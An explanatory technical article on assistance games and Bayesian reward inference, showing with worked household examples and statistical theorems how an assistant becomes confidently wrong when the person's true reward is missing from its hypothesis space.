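# Confident convergence on a wrong reward when the true reward cannot be represented

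## Inferring a person's reward, and what it means for the right one to be missing

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working toward a goal that only the person knows. The goal is a reward function, which gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. The machine, or assistant, starts with a set of reward functions the person might have and shifts its belief toward those that better explain what the person does. AI safety researchers took an interest in the model because an assistant that is unsure of its goal has a reason to ask before acting and to accept correction. This argument assumes that the person's actual reward function is in the set. If it is missing, more evidence usually makes the assistant surer of whichever available reward function best fits the person's behavior, and that function may be badly wrong.

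### The game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form, and assistance games are still called CIRL, after the title's initials. Suppose a household robot shares the evening chores with a woman called Ana. Both of them act, and each sees what the other does. Both are scored by Ana's reward, which she knows and the robot doesn't.

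The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions change the state, and a set Θ of possible reward parameters. Each parameter θ specifies one reward function. At the start, the first state and θ are drawn from a probability distribution that both players know, but only Ana observes θ. Because both players receive the same payoff, Ana gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so nobody has to program in either behavior.

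Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the two players can do as well as possible even if the robot's behaviour depends only on the current state and its current belief about θ, which makes planning easier. But such a robot cannot retain anything its belief cannot represent, however often Ana shows it. This problem doesn't arise in the game as defined, because nature draws θ from the same distribution that the robot starts with, so the right reward is always in the set.

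### From behaviour to belief

The set of reward functions to which the robot gives any probability at all is its hypothesis space. Suppose it holds two. On one, Ana wants to save electricity; on the other, she wants to save time. Each evening she either washes the dishes by hand or runs the dishwasher. The robot's belief before it sees anything is the prior. The probability that a given reward assigns to what Ana then does is the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies them and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the updated belief, the posterior:

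$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

Here *r* is a reward and *c* is the choice that the robot observed. The likelihood needs a model of how people choose, and a model in which Ana always picks her best option would break the first time she slipped. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the standard noisy alternative, known as Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its reward:

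$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c'} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options, only the gap between their rewards matters. If the gap is 1, the person picks the better option 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, and 99% at β = 5. Suppose hand-washing scores 1 higher than the dishwasher under the electricity reward and 1 lower under the time reward. The robot assumes β = 1 and starts by giving each reward a 50% probability. After it sees the person wash by hand one evening, its probability for the electricity reward rises to 73%. A second evening of hand-washing raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%.

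This formula is used well beyond household robots. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes it as the default model of noisy choice in reinforcement learning. It also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where developers train a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that developers normally treat β as one fixed number in RLHF, and proposes lowering it wherever cognitive bias is likely to distort a judgment. Jeon and colleagues also apply the formula to behaviour that nobody intends as feedback. If Ana switches the robot off, she has chosen "off" over letting it carry on, and the robot can update on that choice as it does on the dishes.

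Some measure has to tell how well a hypothesis matches a person, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average log-likelihood, per observation, that a hypothesis loses against the process that really produces the data:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_r) = \sum_c p(c)\,\log\frac{p(c)}{q_r(c)}$$

In this formula, *p(c)* is how often Ana actually makes choice *c*, and *q_r(c)* is how often she would make it if her reward were *r*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two agree on every choice. Suppose Ana washes by hand nine evenings in ten. The electricity reward predicts 73% and has a divergence of 0.088 in natural logarithms, while the time reward predicts 27% and has a divergence of 0.888. Electricity is therefore the closest representable reward, and updating generally settles on it. Neither divergence is zero, so none of the robot's hypotheses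 exactly matches Ana's behavior, and statisticians would call the robot's model misspecified.

### Ways for a reward to be missing

Ana wants quiet because her baby sleeps next to the kitchen and the dishwasher is loud. She doesn't care about electricity. The robot's hypothesis space doesn't include a reward for quiet, so that reward has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it because zero times any likelihood is zero. Such a reward is called unrepresentable. The true reward can be unrepresentable even when a wrong one fits the data well. If the designers had set β at 2.2, the electricity reward would predict her rate of nine evenings in ten exactly, with a divergence of zero, even though her real reason would still be missing from the hypothesis space.

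The simplest cause is a missing feature. Designers often build a reward as a weighted sum of things the robot measures. If it measures electricity and minutes but not noise, no choice of weights can represent a preference for quiet. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) worked with a robot arm that had no feature for its distance from the person, and it interpreted a push meant to keep it away from her as information about the table. They also argue that any model will eventually fail to capture the motive behind some human action. Hadfield-Menell's thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), shows that a robot with this kind of gap that tries to improve on a person's orders will keep taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely.

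A robot can also measure the right things but combine them in the wrong form. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, looks for a Markov reward, one that depends only on the present state. If Ana wants the windows cleaned once a month and no more often, the value of cleaning them today depends on what happened last week, which the windows' present state may not reveal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that for some tasks and environments no Markov reward expresses the task, and gives efficient algorithms for identifying those tasks. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) extends the inference to rewards that depend on history, so designers can address the problem if they suspect that history matters.

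Other writers object to representing a person's values with a single number. A single utility function implies that the person can rank any two outcomes, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a safe assistant has to allow for people who can't. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) goes further and concludes that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. He bases this on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values share no common measure, and he names assistance games among the methods that assume such a function. If he is right, the true reward is missing from every assistance game about human values as a whole. His conclusion depends on Berlin's pluralism, which philosophers dispute. Spizzirri also grants that a fixed specification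 is often adequate for a bounded tool under outside monitoring, and a dishwashing robot may well be such a tool.

The possible rewards can also be a finite list of goals. Most work on assistance games before 2025 used about ten possible rewards or fewer, in small grid worlds where the person wanted, for example, lemons or gemstones. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) instead used a building game in Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, each a structure made of blocks. But every one of these rewards gives +1 for a correct block and −1 for a wrong one, regardless of who places it, so none of them matches the reward of a player who wants to place the roof herself.

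A person's reward can also change over time. CIRL treats θ as static, but Ana only began to care about quiet when the baby arrived. If each of a robot's hypotheses is a single fixed reward, none of them describes a person who wanted speed in spring and quiet in autumn, even if both rewards are in its set. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption by letting the preference differ between rounds of a repeated game, with the assistant seeing the reward from each round. Its algorithms are guaranteed to earn a fraction 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. But the preferences still come from a finite set, and the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The paper also proves fundamental limits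 on learning when preferences respond to earlier rounds. This exception matters because a robot that lives with someone will probably change what she wants.

### Improbable, indistinguishable and misread rewards

Evidence can make an improbable reward probable, but it can't do this for a reward that is missing. Suppose the designers had given quiet a prior probability of one in a thousand and split the rest evenly between electricity and time. Let the quiet reward put hand-washing 2.2 above the dishwasher, so that at β = 1 it predicts hand-washing on nine evenings in ten. Its log probability then gains on that of the electricity reward by an average of 0.088 an evening, the KL divergence worked out above, and the two become equally probable after about 70 evenings. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the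 general rule that a Bayesian's total loss in predictive accuracy relative to any one hypothesis is limited by that hypothesis's prior probability. The limit is 6.9 in natural logarithms for a prior of one in a thousand, and there is no limit if the prior is zero. This bound applies only to predictions, not to the harm the robot might do during those 70 evenings if it acted on the electricity reward and turned off the nursery heater.

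A different problem arises when the evidence cannot distinguish between two rewards. If Ana pays a flat rate for power, "save electricity" and "keep the bill down" predict the same choices about dishes, so the odds between them stay at their prior value however long the robot watches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that many reward functions are generally consistent with the same behaviour. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person compares two routes past a rug. Her choice is evidence about the rug but not about the destination, because both routes end at the same place. The choice formula adds another ambiguity, because doubling every reward while halving β changes no probability.

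In this case the robot remains uncertain. That uncertainty is harmless while the remaining candidate rewards lead to the same action, and it gives the robot a reason to ask when they differ on something important. If the robot cannot represent the true reward, it can lose this uncertainty and become confident in a wrong one.

A wrong model of how the person chooses is the hardest of these to keep separate, because it is misspecification as well. The true reward is in the space with positive probability, but the robot misreads the evidence for it. *Embedded Agency*'s bound is no protection, since it attaches to a reward together with its assumed likelihood. There are several ways to get the likelihood wrong:

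- Ana may be teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that in an assistance game the meaning of one action depends on the human's entire policy, so the same act is different evidence from someone who is demonstrating and someone who is just getting the dishes done. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot that takes a teaching human literally does better than a robot that reads lessons into a human who isn't giving any.
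- She may still be finding out what she likes. Boltzmann rationality is not itself a model of learning, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out. In the simulations of *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), an assistant that ignored the person's learning could leave her worse off than no assistant at all.

How much such errors matter is unsettled. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, however, reward error fell steadily as the model came closer to real behaviour. This is encouraging for a designer who has the right reward in the set but a poor likelihood. It doesn't help in Ana's case, because even a perfect model of how she chooses would leave quiet at zero.

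### Why designers do not include every reward

The obvious remedy is a larger set of rewards, but the first obstacle is computation. Bayes' rule sums over every reward in the space. Jeon and colleagues call exact inference "often intractable", and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses an approximation. Acting on the belief is even harder. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce a CIRL game to a single planning problem whose number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of rewards, so each added reward adds another full set of world states to plan over. In the Minecraft game, a standard learning algorithm produced an assistant that built essentially none of the goal structure. Laidlaw and colleagues' own method, which plans with a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the rewards, raised that to 27% with a simulated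 partner and reduced the partner's work from about 200 block actions to 158. This is real progress, but every reward in that space has the same simple form.

The prior is the other obstacle, and faster computers don't remove it. Probabilities sum to one, so a larger space of rewards leaves less probability for each. Singling out one of 10<sup>400</sup> equally likely goals takes at least 1,300 yes-or-no answers, more than anyone will give about a house. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by drawing goals from a collection of real player-built houses, where a few blocks of foundation reveal a good deal about the goal. Their prior is useful because it gives almost no probability to most arrangements of blocks, and any useful prior over human rewards will have to do something similar. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quantifies the risk. If the true reward lies in a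 set of "likely" rewards with probability 1 − δ, and the learning method tolerates the errors in its model of the person on that set, the learner finds an equivalent reward with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem gives no guarantee for the remaining δ, and someone has to guess how large δ is.

*Embedded Agency* uses the name realizability for the general assumption that the process generating the observations has at least some probability in the prior. The Solomonoff prior, which an idealized agent called AIXI reasons with, comes close to guaranteeing this because it gives weight to every program that a universal computer could run. But AIXI cannot be computed, and it would have to be far larger than the world it learns about. A real agent is a small part of its world and cannot hold even one exact model of the whole. A household robot is in this position with respect to Ana, whose reasons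 draw on a life that the robot mostly never sees. Even for AIXI, the bound on loss covers only predictions, and the known results about how well it acts assume realizability.

*Embedded Agency* also lists what can go wrong without realizability. The posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities can be miscalibrated, and an agent can make bad estimates of latent variables, which it infers but never observes. In an assistance game the latent variable is the reward, so a robot can predict Ana's evenings about as well as its best hypothesis allows and still be wrong about what she wants.

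## Why updating settles on the closest reward available

Bayes' rule divides all of the assistant's probability among the rewards in its hypothesis space, leaving none for the possibility that they are all wrong. If the true reward is missing, nearly all of the probability usually collects on the closest representable reward as the person makes more choices. A few lines of algebra show why for a finite hypothesis space.

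### The odds between two rewards

Suppose the assistant has watched *n* choices, *c*₁ to *cₙ*, and compare two of its rewards, *r*₁ and *r*₂. Dividing one posterior probability by the other cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule, and taking logarithms turns the product of likelihoods into a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(r_1 \mid c_1,\dots,c_n)}{P(r_2 \mid c_1,\dots,c_n)} = \log\frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{q_{r_1}(c_i)}{q_{r_2}(c_i)}$$

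Each choice adds one term. The term is positive if *r*₁ gave that choice the higher probability and negative if *r*₂ did. Now suppose that the choices are independent draws from the person's real behaviour *p*. The average size of a term is then

$$\sum_c p(c)\log\frac{q_{r_1}(c)}{q_{r_2}(c)} = \sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q_{r_2}(c)} - \sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q_{r_1}(c)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{r_2}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_{r_1})$$

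So *n* choices move the log odds, on average, by *n* times the difference between the two divergences. *On convergence rates of Bayesian predictive densities and posterior distributions* (Martin and Hong, 2018) uses the same fact as a chain rule, in which the divergence for *n* independent observations is *n* times the divergence for one. By the law of large numbers, the total change in the log odds divided by *n* approaches that difference with probability one. If *r*₁ is closer than *r*₂, the odds of *r*₁ over *r*₂ therefore grow exponentially. With a finite list of rewards and a single closest one, this is true against every other reward, so the combined probability of the others goes to zero and the probability of the closest goes to one.

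The argument requires the divergences to be finite, and a divergence is infinite if a hypothesis gives probability zero to something the person does. Boltzmann rationality prevents this because it gives every available choice a positive probability, as long as β and the rewards are finite. For the same reason, no single choice can rule out a reward.

The true reward affects the result only through the person's behaviour, and the behaviour matters only through the difference between two divergences. A pair of rewards with divergences of 0.01 and 0.19 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms) gives the same average growth in confidence as a pair with divergences of 1.01 and 1.19, even though both rewards in the second pair describe the person very badly. A posterior probability of 99.9% is relative to the other rewards on the list, so it doesn't show whether any of them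 is good.

The prior adds only a constant to the log odds. A low prior on the closest reward therefore delays convergence to that reward, as it did for quiet in the dishwasher example, but cannot prevent it.

### Fifty choices between appliances

In this constructed example, Ana is buying appliances for a block of flats. A shopping assistant shows her two at a time and she takes one. She cares only about quiet, and she takes the quieter one 95% of the time. The assistant records speed and price but not noise. Its hypothesis space holds two rewards, "wants slow" and "wants cheap". Each assigns the appliance it favours a reward 1 higher than the other's. The assistant assumes β = 1, so each hypothesis predicts that Ana will take the favoured appliance 73% of the time. The assistant starts by giving each a 50% probability.

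In this shop, the slower appliance is also the quieter one in 70% of pairs. Ana takes the slower appliance when it is quieter and she doesn't slip, or when it is louder and she does, which happens 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68% of the time. Price is independent of both speed and noise, so she takes the cheaper appliance 50% of the time.

In half of the pairs, the slower appliance is also the cheaper one, so the two rewards predict the same choice and the odds don't change whatever Ana does. In the other half, the predictions differ. If Ana takes the slower, more expensive appliance, the odds in favour of "wants slow" rise by a factor of *e*, about 2.7, and an assistant that started at even odds is now 73% sure of it. If she takes the faster, cheaper one, the odds fall by the same factor. Overall, each choice changes the log odds by +1 with probability 0.34, by −1 with probability 0.16, and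 by 0 with probability 0.50, for an average change of +0.18.

The difference between the two rewards' divergences is the same figure. Each divergence is an average over the kinds of pair that Ana meets, weighted by how often she meets them. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) defines divergence this way for predictions that depend on circumstances. In both kinds of pair, "wants slow" predicts that Ana will take the slower appliance 73% of the time, while the real rate is 68%, so its divergence is about 0.006 nats. "Wants cheap" does equally well where the slower appliance is the cheaper one. Where it isn't, "wants cheap" predicts that she will take the slower one only 27% of the time, and its divergence is 0.366 nats. Its average is about 0.186 nats, which is 0.18 more than the average for "wants slow".

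After 50 choices the average log odds are 9, or about 8,100 to 1 in favour of "wants slow". An assistant with those odds gives that reward a probability of 99.99%. But Ana doesn't prefer slow appliances, and would happily take a fast one if it were quiet.

Individual histories vary a good deal around this average. The standard deviation is about 0.68 per choice and grows with the square root of the number of choices, reaching 4.8 after 50. Odds within one standard deviation of the average range from about 64 to 1 up to a million to 1. In roughly one history in forty, "wants cheap" is still ahead after 50 choices. Such histories become rarer as Ana keeps shopping, because the average lead grows in proportion to *n*, faster than the spread.

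Ana's early choices can also mislead the assistant more often than its model predicts. The chance that the log odds ever reach −3, where the assistant is 95% sure of "wants cheap", is (0.32/0.68)³, or about 10%. If "wants slow" described Ana's choices correctly, the chance would be 5%. A correct model limits how often a worse hypothesis can gain a convincing lead by luck. That limit no longer holds when the model is wrong, even here, where the better hypothesis's prediction of Ana's behaviour is off by only five percentage points.

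If Ana chose more carefully, her choices would be clearer evidence of what she wants, but the assistant would become confident in the wrong reward sooner. Without any slips, she would take the slower appliance 70% of the time instead of 68%, and the average gain for "wants slow" would rise from 0.18 to 0.20 nats per choice.

### The catalogue decides which reward is closest

The closest reward is the available one whose predicted behaviour diverges least from the person's actual behaviour, averaged over the situations in which the person was observed. It need not be the one that most resembles the true reward. If those situations change, a different reward can become the closest even if the person has not changed.

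The appliance example shows the dependence clearly, because the average gain for "wants slow" equals the share of choices in which Ana takes the slower appliance minus the share in which she takes the cheaper one. Suppose her taste stays fixed and price stays independent of everything else, but she visits shops with different stock.

| Share of pairs where the slower appliance is quieter | How often Ana takes the slower one | Divergence of "wants slow" (nats) | Divergence of "wants cheap" (nats) | Closest reward |
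|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 0.048 | 0.408 | "wants slow", by 0.36 |
| 70% | 68% | 0.006 | 0.186 | "wants slow", by 0.18 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.120 | 0.120 | neither |
| 40% | 41% | 0.226 | 0.136 | "wants cheap", by 0.09 |

In the last shop, slow appliances are mostly old and loud, so Ana avoids them. The assistant becomes convinced that she wants cheap appliances, although she ignores price, which is unrelated to noise. "Wants cheap" describes her badly, with a divergence more than twenty times that of "wants slow" in the shop where slow machines are quieter in 70% of pairs. The assistant still settles on it because "wants slow" fits her choices in the last shop even worse. The assistant needs more choices to reach odds of 1,000 to 1, about 77 on average instead of 38, but it ends up just as sure.

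The assumed β also affects the fit, as the top row shows. Speed predicts noise very well there, but "wants slow" fits worse than it does at 70%, because the assistant expects Ana to take the slower appliance 73% of the time and she takes it 86% of the time. A small divergence can come from a good proxy or from a mediocre one that happens to match the assumed level of error.

If the assistant picks which appliances to show, it also influences which reward is closest. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies such learners, whose actions help produce the data they learn from.

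### When the rewards form a continuum

Most designers let the assistant learn numerical weights on the features it records rather than choose between two rewards. The hypothesis space is then a continuum, so no single reward can receive all the probability. Instead, the posterior concentrates in an ever smaller region around the closest reward.

Berk (1966) proved the earliest general theorem of this kind in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain regularity conditions, the posterior is eventually confined to a set that he calls the asymptotic carrier. The set depends on the model, where the prior puts its probability, and the real distribution of the observations. Bunke and Milhaud (1998), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes Estimates Under Possibly Incorrect Models*, identify it as the set of points with the smallest divergence and prove a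 stronger form of convergence to it. The set can contain more than one point. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions for convergence to a single point and showed that exponential models, a large family that includes the normal distribution, behave well under mild assumptions.

Bunke and Milhaud show that for exponential models the closest parameter is unique and is the one at which the model's average equals the real average. Boltzmann choice over weighted features is such a model once the person's options are fixed, so updating moves toward the weights under which the predicted choices have, on average, the same recorded features as the person's actual choices. In the original shop, where the slower appliance is quieter in 70% of pairs, the closest weights are 0.75 on slowness and zero on cheapness. With those weights the assistant predicts that Ana will take the slower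 appliance 68% of the time whatever the prices are, which matches her actual choices. After 50 choices a typical 95% interval for the weight on slowness runs from about 0.16 to 1.35, and after 1,000 choices from 0.62 to 0.89. The fit is perfect as far as speed and price can show, but noise still has no weight because the assistant's model has no feature for it.

The best-known modern theorem covers spaces with infinitely many parameters. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove that the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest divergence and give the rate at which it does so. In plain words, their main theorem assumes that:

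- the observations are independent and all come from one fixed distribution;
- some hypothesis in the space is closest, and its divergence is finite;
- the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses that fit nearly as well as the closest one;
- the space is not so rich that a manageable number of statistical tests can't separate the closest hypothesis from those far away from it.

A finite list with a single closest reward meets the last two conditions automatically, which is why the short derivation was enough. Larger spaces may not meet them. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give two examples showing that it isn't enough to guarantee convergence for the prior to give some probability to every neighbourhood of the closest hypothesis, as measured by divergence. They also extend the results to independent observations from different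 distributions, though they call this part preliminary. The extension matters for assistants because someone like Ana faces different choices from month to month. It doesn't cover a person whose later choices depend on her earlier ones, for example because she is still learning what she likes.

The closest hypothesis is sometimes the one a user of the model wants. In one of Kleijn and van der Vaart's applications, a statistician estimates a curve from noisy measurements and wrongly assumes that the errors are normally distributed. The posterior still settles on the right curve, and the statistician didn't need to know the distribution of the noise. An assistant can likewise learn the right reward if its model is wrong only about how Ana slips, but not if the model leaves out the thing she cares about. How much this harms her is a separate question, because a small divergence means that the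 model's predictions are close, not that the outcomes are good.

### Intervals that shrink to the wrong width

An assistant that has learned a weight or a target can also give a 95% credible interval, a range that holds 95% of its posterior probability. If the model is right and the data are plentiful, about 95% of such intervals, each computed from fresh data, contain the true value. Statisticians call this percentage the coverage. This result follows from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. In *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), Kleijn and van der Vaart worked out what happens to the theorem when the model is wrong.

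The posterior still approaches a bell curve that narrows in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. Its centre approaches the closest point in the model. But its width depends on the model's assumptions about how variable the data are, and the real variability may be different. As a result, the intervals don't have the right coverage even for the closest point, let alone for the truth.

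Their simplest example can be adapted to a thermostat. Suppose the assistant learns Ana's preferred temperature from the settings she picks, and assumes they scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1 degree. They actually scatter by 3 degrees, because she also reacts to the weather. The closest point is still her real average, so the assistant's target is sensible. After 100 settings, its 95% interval extends 0.2 degrees either side of its estimate, but the estimate varies from one set of 100 to the next with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees. The interval contains her real average only about 49% of the time. More settings don't raise that percentage, because the interval and the real error shrink at the same rate.

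If her settings really scatter by only half a degree, the interval is instead twice as wide as it needs to be and contains her average more than 99.9% of the time. Kleijn and van der Vaart note that the coverage can come arbitrarily close to zero or to one, depending on the real variance.

The general formula uses two quantities. *V* measures how steeply the divergence rises as the parameter moves away from the closest point, and *J* measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood varies from one observation to the next. After *n* observations the posterior has variance *V*⁻¹/*n*, while the real variance of its centre is *V*⁻¹*JV*⁻¹/*n*, called the sandwich variance. In a correct model *V* and *J* are equal, so the two variances agree. In the thermostat example *V* is 1 and *J* is 9. Later work has found the same mismatch in more complicated settings. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem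 for hierarchical models* (2023) finds that credible sets in models with several layers can be overconfident or conservative, and *Variational bagging* (2025) looks for better measures of uncertainty in response to the mismatch.

So an assistant's narrow interval can be wrong in two unrelated ways. It may have the wrong width for the quantity it estimates, as with the thermostat. Or it may have the right width but estimate a quantity other than the one the person cares about, as with the weight on slowness, where 95% intervals contain 0.75 about 95% of the time. The sandwich formula corrects the width, but it cannot make the model include noise.

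### Two equally wrong rewards

The derivation assumed a single closest reward. In the shop where slow appliances are quieter in exactly half of the pairs, "wants slow" and "wants cheap" tie for closest. Both have a divergence of 0.120 nats, so the average change in the log odds between them is zero.

The assistant stays undecided between saving electricity and keeping the bill down, at about 50% each, because they predict the same choices. But "wants slow" and "wants cheap" make different predictions, and each choice on which they disagree moves the log odds up or down by 1. The moves average zero but don't cancel, so the log odds follow a random walk whose typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of choices. The assistant is more than 95% sure of one of the two rewards in about 72% of histories after 100 choices, 91% after 1,000 and 97% after 10,000. Chance determines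 which reward it is sure of, so two copies of the assistant that start from the same prior and watch Ana in different weeks can end up certain of different rewards.

A random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often, so the assistant keeps switching from near-certainty in one reward to near-certainty in the other, with longer and longer stretches between switches. Berk allowed for this situation by letting the asymptotic carrier contain several points, and gave an example in which the posterior never converges to any fixed distribution over them. In an example by Bunke and Milhaud, the data average zero, and the closest hypotheses are two values at equal distances on either side of zero. For large samples, the posterior is concentrated near one value or the other, each with probability of about one half. The posterior mean keeps moving across the whole interval between them forever,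 although no point inside the interval is a closest hypothesis.

*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) proves a general result for two misspecified models. The posterior probability of one of them converges to a random variable that is either 0 or 1. The two outcomes are equally likely if the models are equally wrong, and the better model is more likely to win if it has a small advantage relative to the noise. The bagged posterior averages the posteriors from many resampled versions of the data. Its limit can take any value between 0 and 1, and it is far less likely to strongly support the worse model. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) connects the random walk in the log odds to the general rule that the closest model wins when one exists.

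Biologists saw this effect before they had an explanation for it. They had long noticed that Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees from molecular sequences gave suspiciously high probabilities to particular trees. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) attributes this to comparing models that are nearly equally wrong, in which case the method supports one with high confidence and rejects the others.

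A designer has two reasons not to ignore an exact tie, even if it seems like a coincidence. The first is that a near tie behaves like an exact one for a long time. If the slower appliance were quieter in 52% of pairs, "wants slow" would gain only 0.018 nats per choice, and it would take about 6,200 choices before its average lead was twice the standard deviation. Nobody buys that many appliances, so in practice chance would strongly affect which reward the assistant believed.

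Symmetry can also produce ties. Bunke and Milhaud mention a construction by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman in which a model with only one peak is fitted to data with two, and two wrong values, one on each side of the true centre, fit equally well. For example, suppose Ana and her partner use the thermostat equally often, and she sets it to about 18 degrees while he sets it to about 22. The assistant assumes that all the settings reflect one person's taste. It also assumes that they follow a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1 degree, a bell-like curve with thick tails, so it treats distant settings as flukes. Two temperatures then fit equally well, about 18.3 and 21.7 degrees. The assistant becomes confident in one of them at random and dismisses the other person's settings as noise.

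### When the posterior misses the closest hypothesis

So far the posterior has always ended up at a closest hypothesis, or moved between several. But Grünwald and van Ommen call it "folk wisdom" that the Bayesian posterior under a wrong model tends to concentrate near the closest distribution, and they present a simple problem in which it does not.

The problem is to fit a curve to points. For each point, the computer flips a fair coin. On heads, it draws a horizontal position at random between −1 and 1 and sets the height to zero plus normally distributed noise. On tails, it places the point at exactly (0, 0), with no noise. The right curve is the flat line at zero. The hypothesis space contains that line as the simplest in a sequence of increasingly complex curves, such as polynomials up to degree 50, and the prior gives the simplest model substantial probability. The model's only error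 is assuming that the noise is the same everywhere.

The flat line is the closest hypothesis in KL divergence and the best predictor by squared error. Yet as the number of points grew, the posterior moved away from it and put most of its probability on increasingly complicated curves that predicted badly. The points at (0, 0) caused this, although each lies exactly on the flat line. With only the noisy points, ordinary Bayesian updating did very well. In a variant with a single model of high but finite dimension, the posterior eventually settled on the flat line, but this took far more data than it would have with a correct model.

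This doesn't contradict the theorems. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the known theorems need much stronger conditions than those for a correct model, and the *Bayesian Analysis* version of their paper shows that the standard theorems don't apply to their regression problem. Their explanation is that a mixture of hypotheses can predict better than any single hypothesis in the space. The posterior can then stay spread over many hypotheses that predict poorly individually but well in combination. They call the result hypercompression, because in information theory good prediction and short description are the same thing.

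The appliance example shows this on a small scale. "Wants slow" overstates Ana's habit, predicting a rate of 73% when the actual rate is 68%. An assistant that permanently kept 11% of its belief on "wants cheap" would predict exactly 68% in the pairs where the two rewards disagree, halving its divergence from 0.0064 to 0.0032. Bayesian updating doesn't keep the 11%, because it assumes that one of the two rewards produces all of Ana's choices, and the evidence steadily favours "wants slow".

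The odds of "wants cheap" against "wants slow" shrink in almost every history, but their average over all possible histories grows by about 6% per choice, because the odds become very high in a few rare histories. In a correct model, that average would stay constant. These rare histories hardly matter when there is only one rival, but when there are enormously many, chance will favor some of them at any given time, and together they can keep a large share of the posterior. Kleijn and van der Vaart's condition on the richness of the space prevents this.

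It is hard to say how often the anomaly would affect an assistant. Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrate it in simulated regression problems, not in reward inference, and they write that whether similar things happen in real data needs further study. Their repair, which gives each observation less weight than Bayes' rule does, worked much better in the same simulations. The anomaly cannot last when the list of rewards is short and one clearly fits best, because the law of large numbers applies to each of the others separately.

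Even with a finite list of rewards, convergence can take too many choices to matter in practice. If the 10<sup>400</sup> goals of the Minecraft game started out equally probable, and each choice lowered the log odds of every other goal against the closest one by 0.18 nats, it would take at least 5,100 choices for the closest goal to become more probable than all the others combined.

Slow convergence isn't a reliable safeguard, though. A posterior that hasn't settled can already favor bad rewards, rather than being spread over many rewards that an assistant would ask about. In the regression experiments, the unsettled posterior had moved most of its probability to curves far worse than the flat line, even though the flat line was available.

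## How far the closest reward can lie from the true one

A reward's KL divergence covers only the situations where the assistant watched the person, but the harm the assistant can do depends on the true reward in the situations it creates later. Skalse (2025) makes a related distinction between two uses of inferred rewards in his thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An engineer who wants to imitate a demonstrator can accept the wrong preferences as long as they help reproduce the behaviour, but an assistant that acts for someone in new circumstances needs the right ones.

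### From the shop to the laundry room

After fifty choices between appliances, the shopping assistant is 99.99% sure that Ana wants slow ones. This does limited harm while the assistant chooses from the same kind of pairs that she saw. It always takes the slower appliance, which is the quieter one in 70% of those pairs. Ana picks the quieter one 95% of the time, and a coin toss would pick it 50% of the time. At β = 1, Ana's 95% corresponds to a reward gap of 2.9 between the quieter and the louder appliance. Compared with always getting the quieter one, she therefore loses on average about 0.9 reward per pair when the assistant chooses, 0.15 when she chooses herself, and 1.5 with a coin toss.

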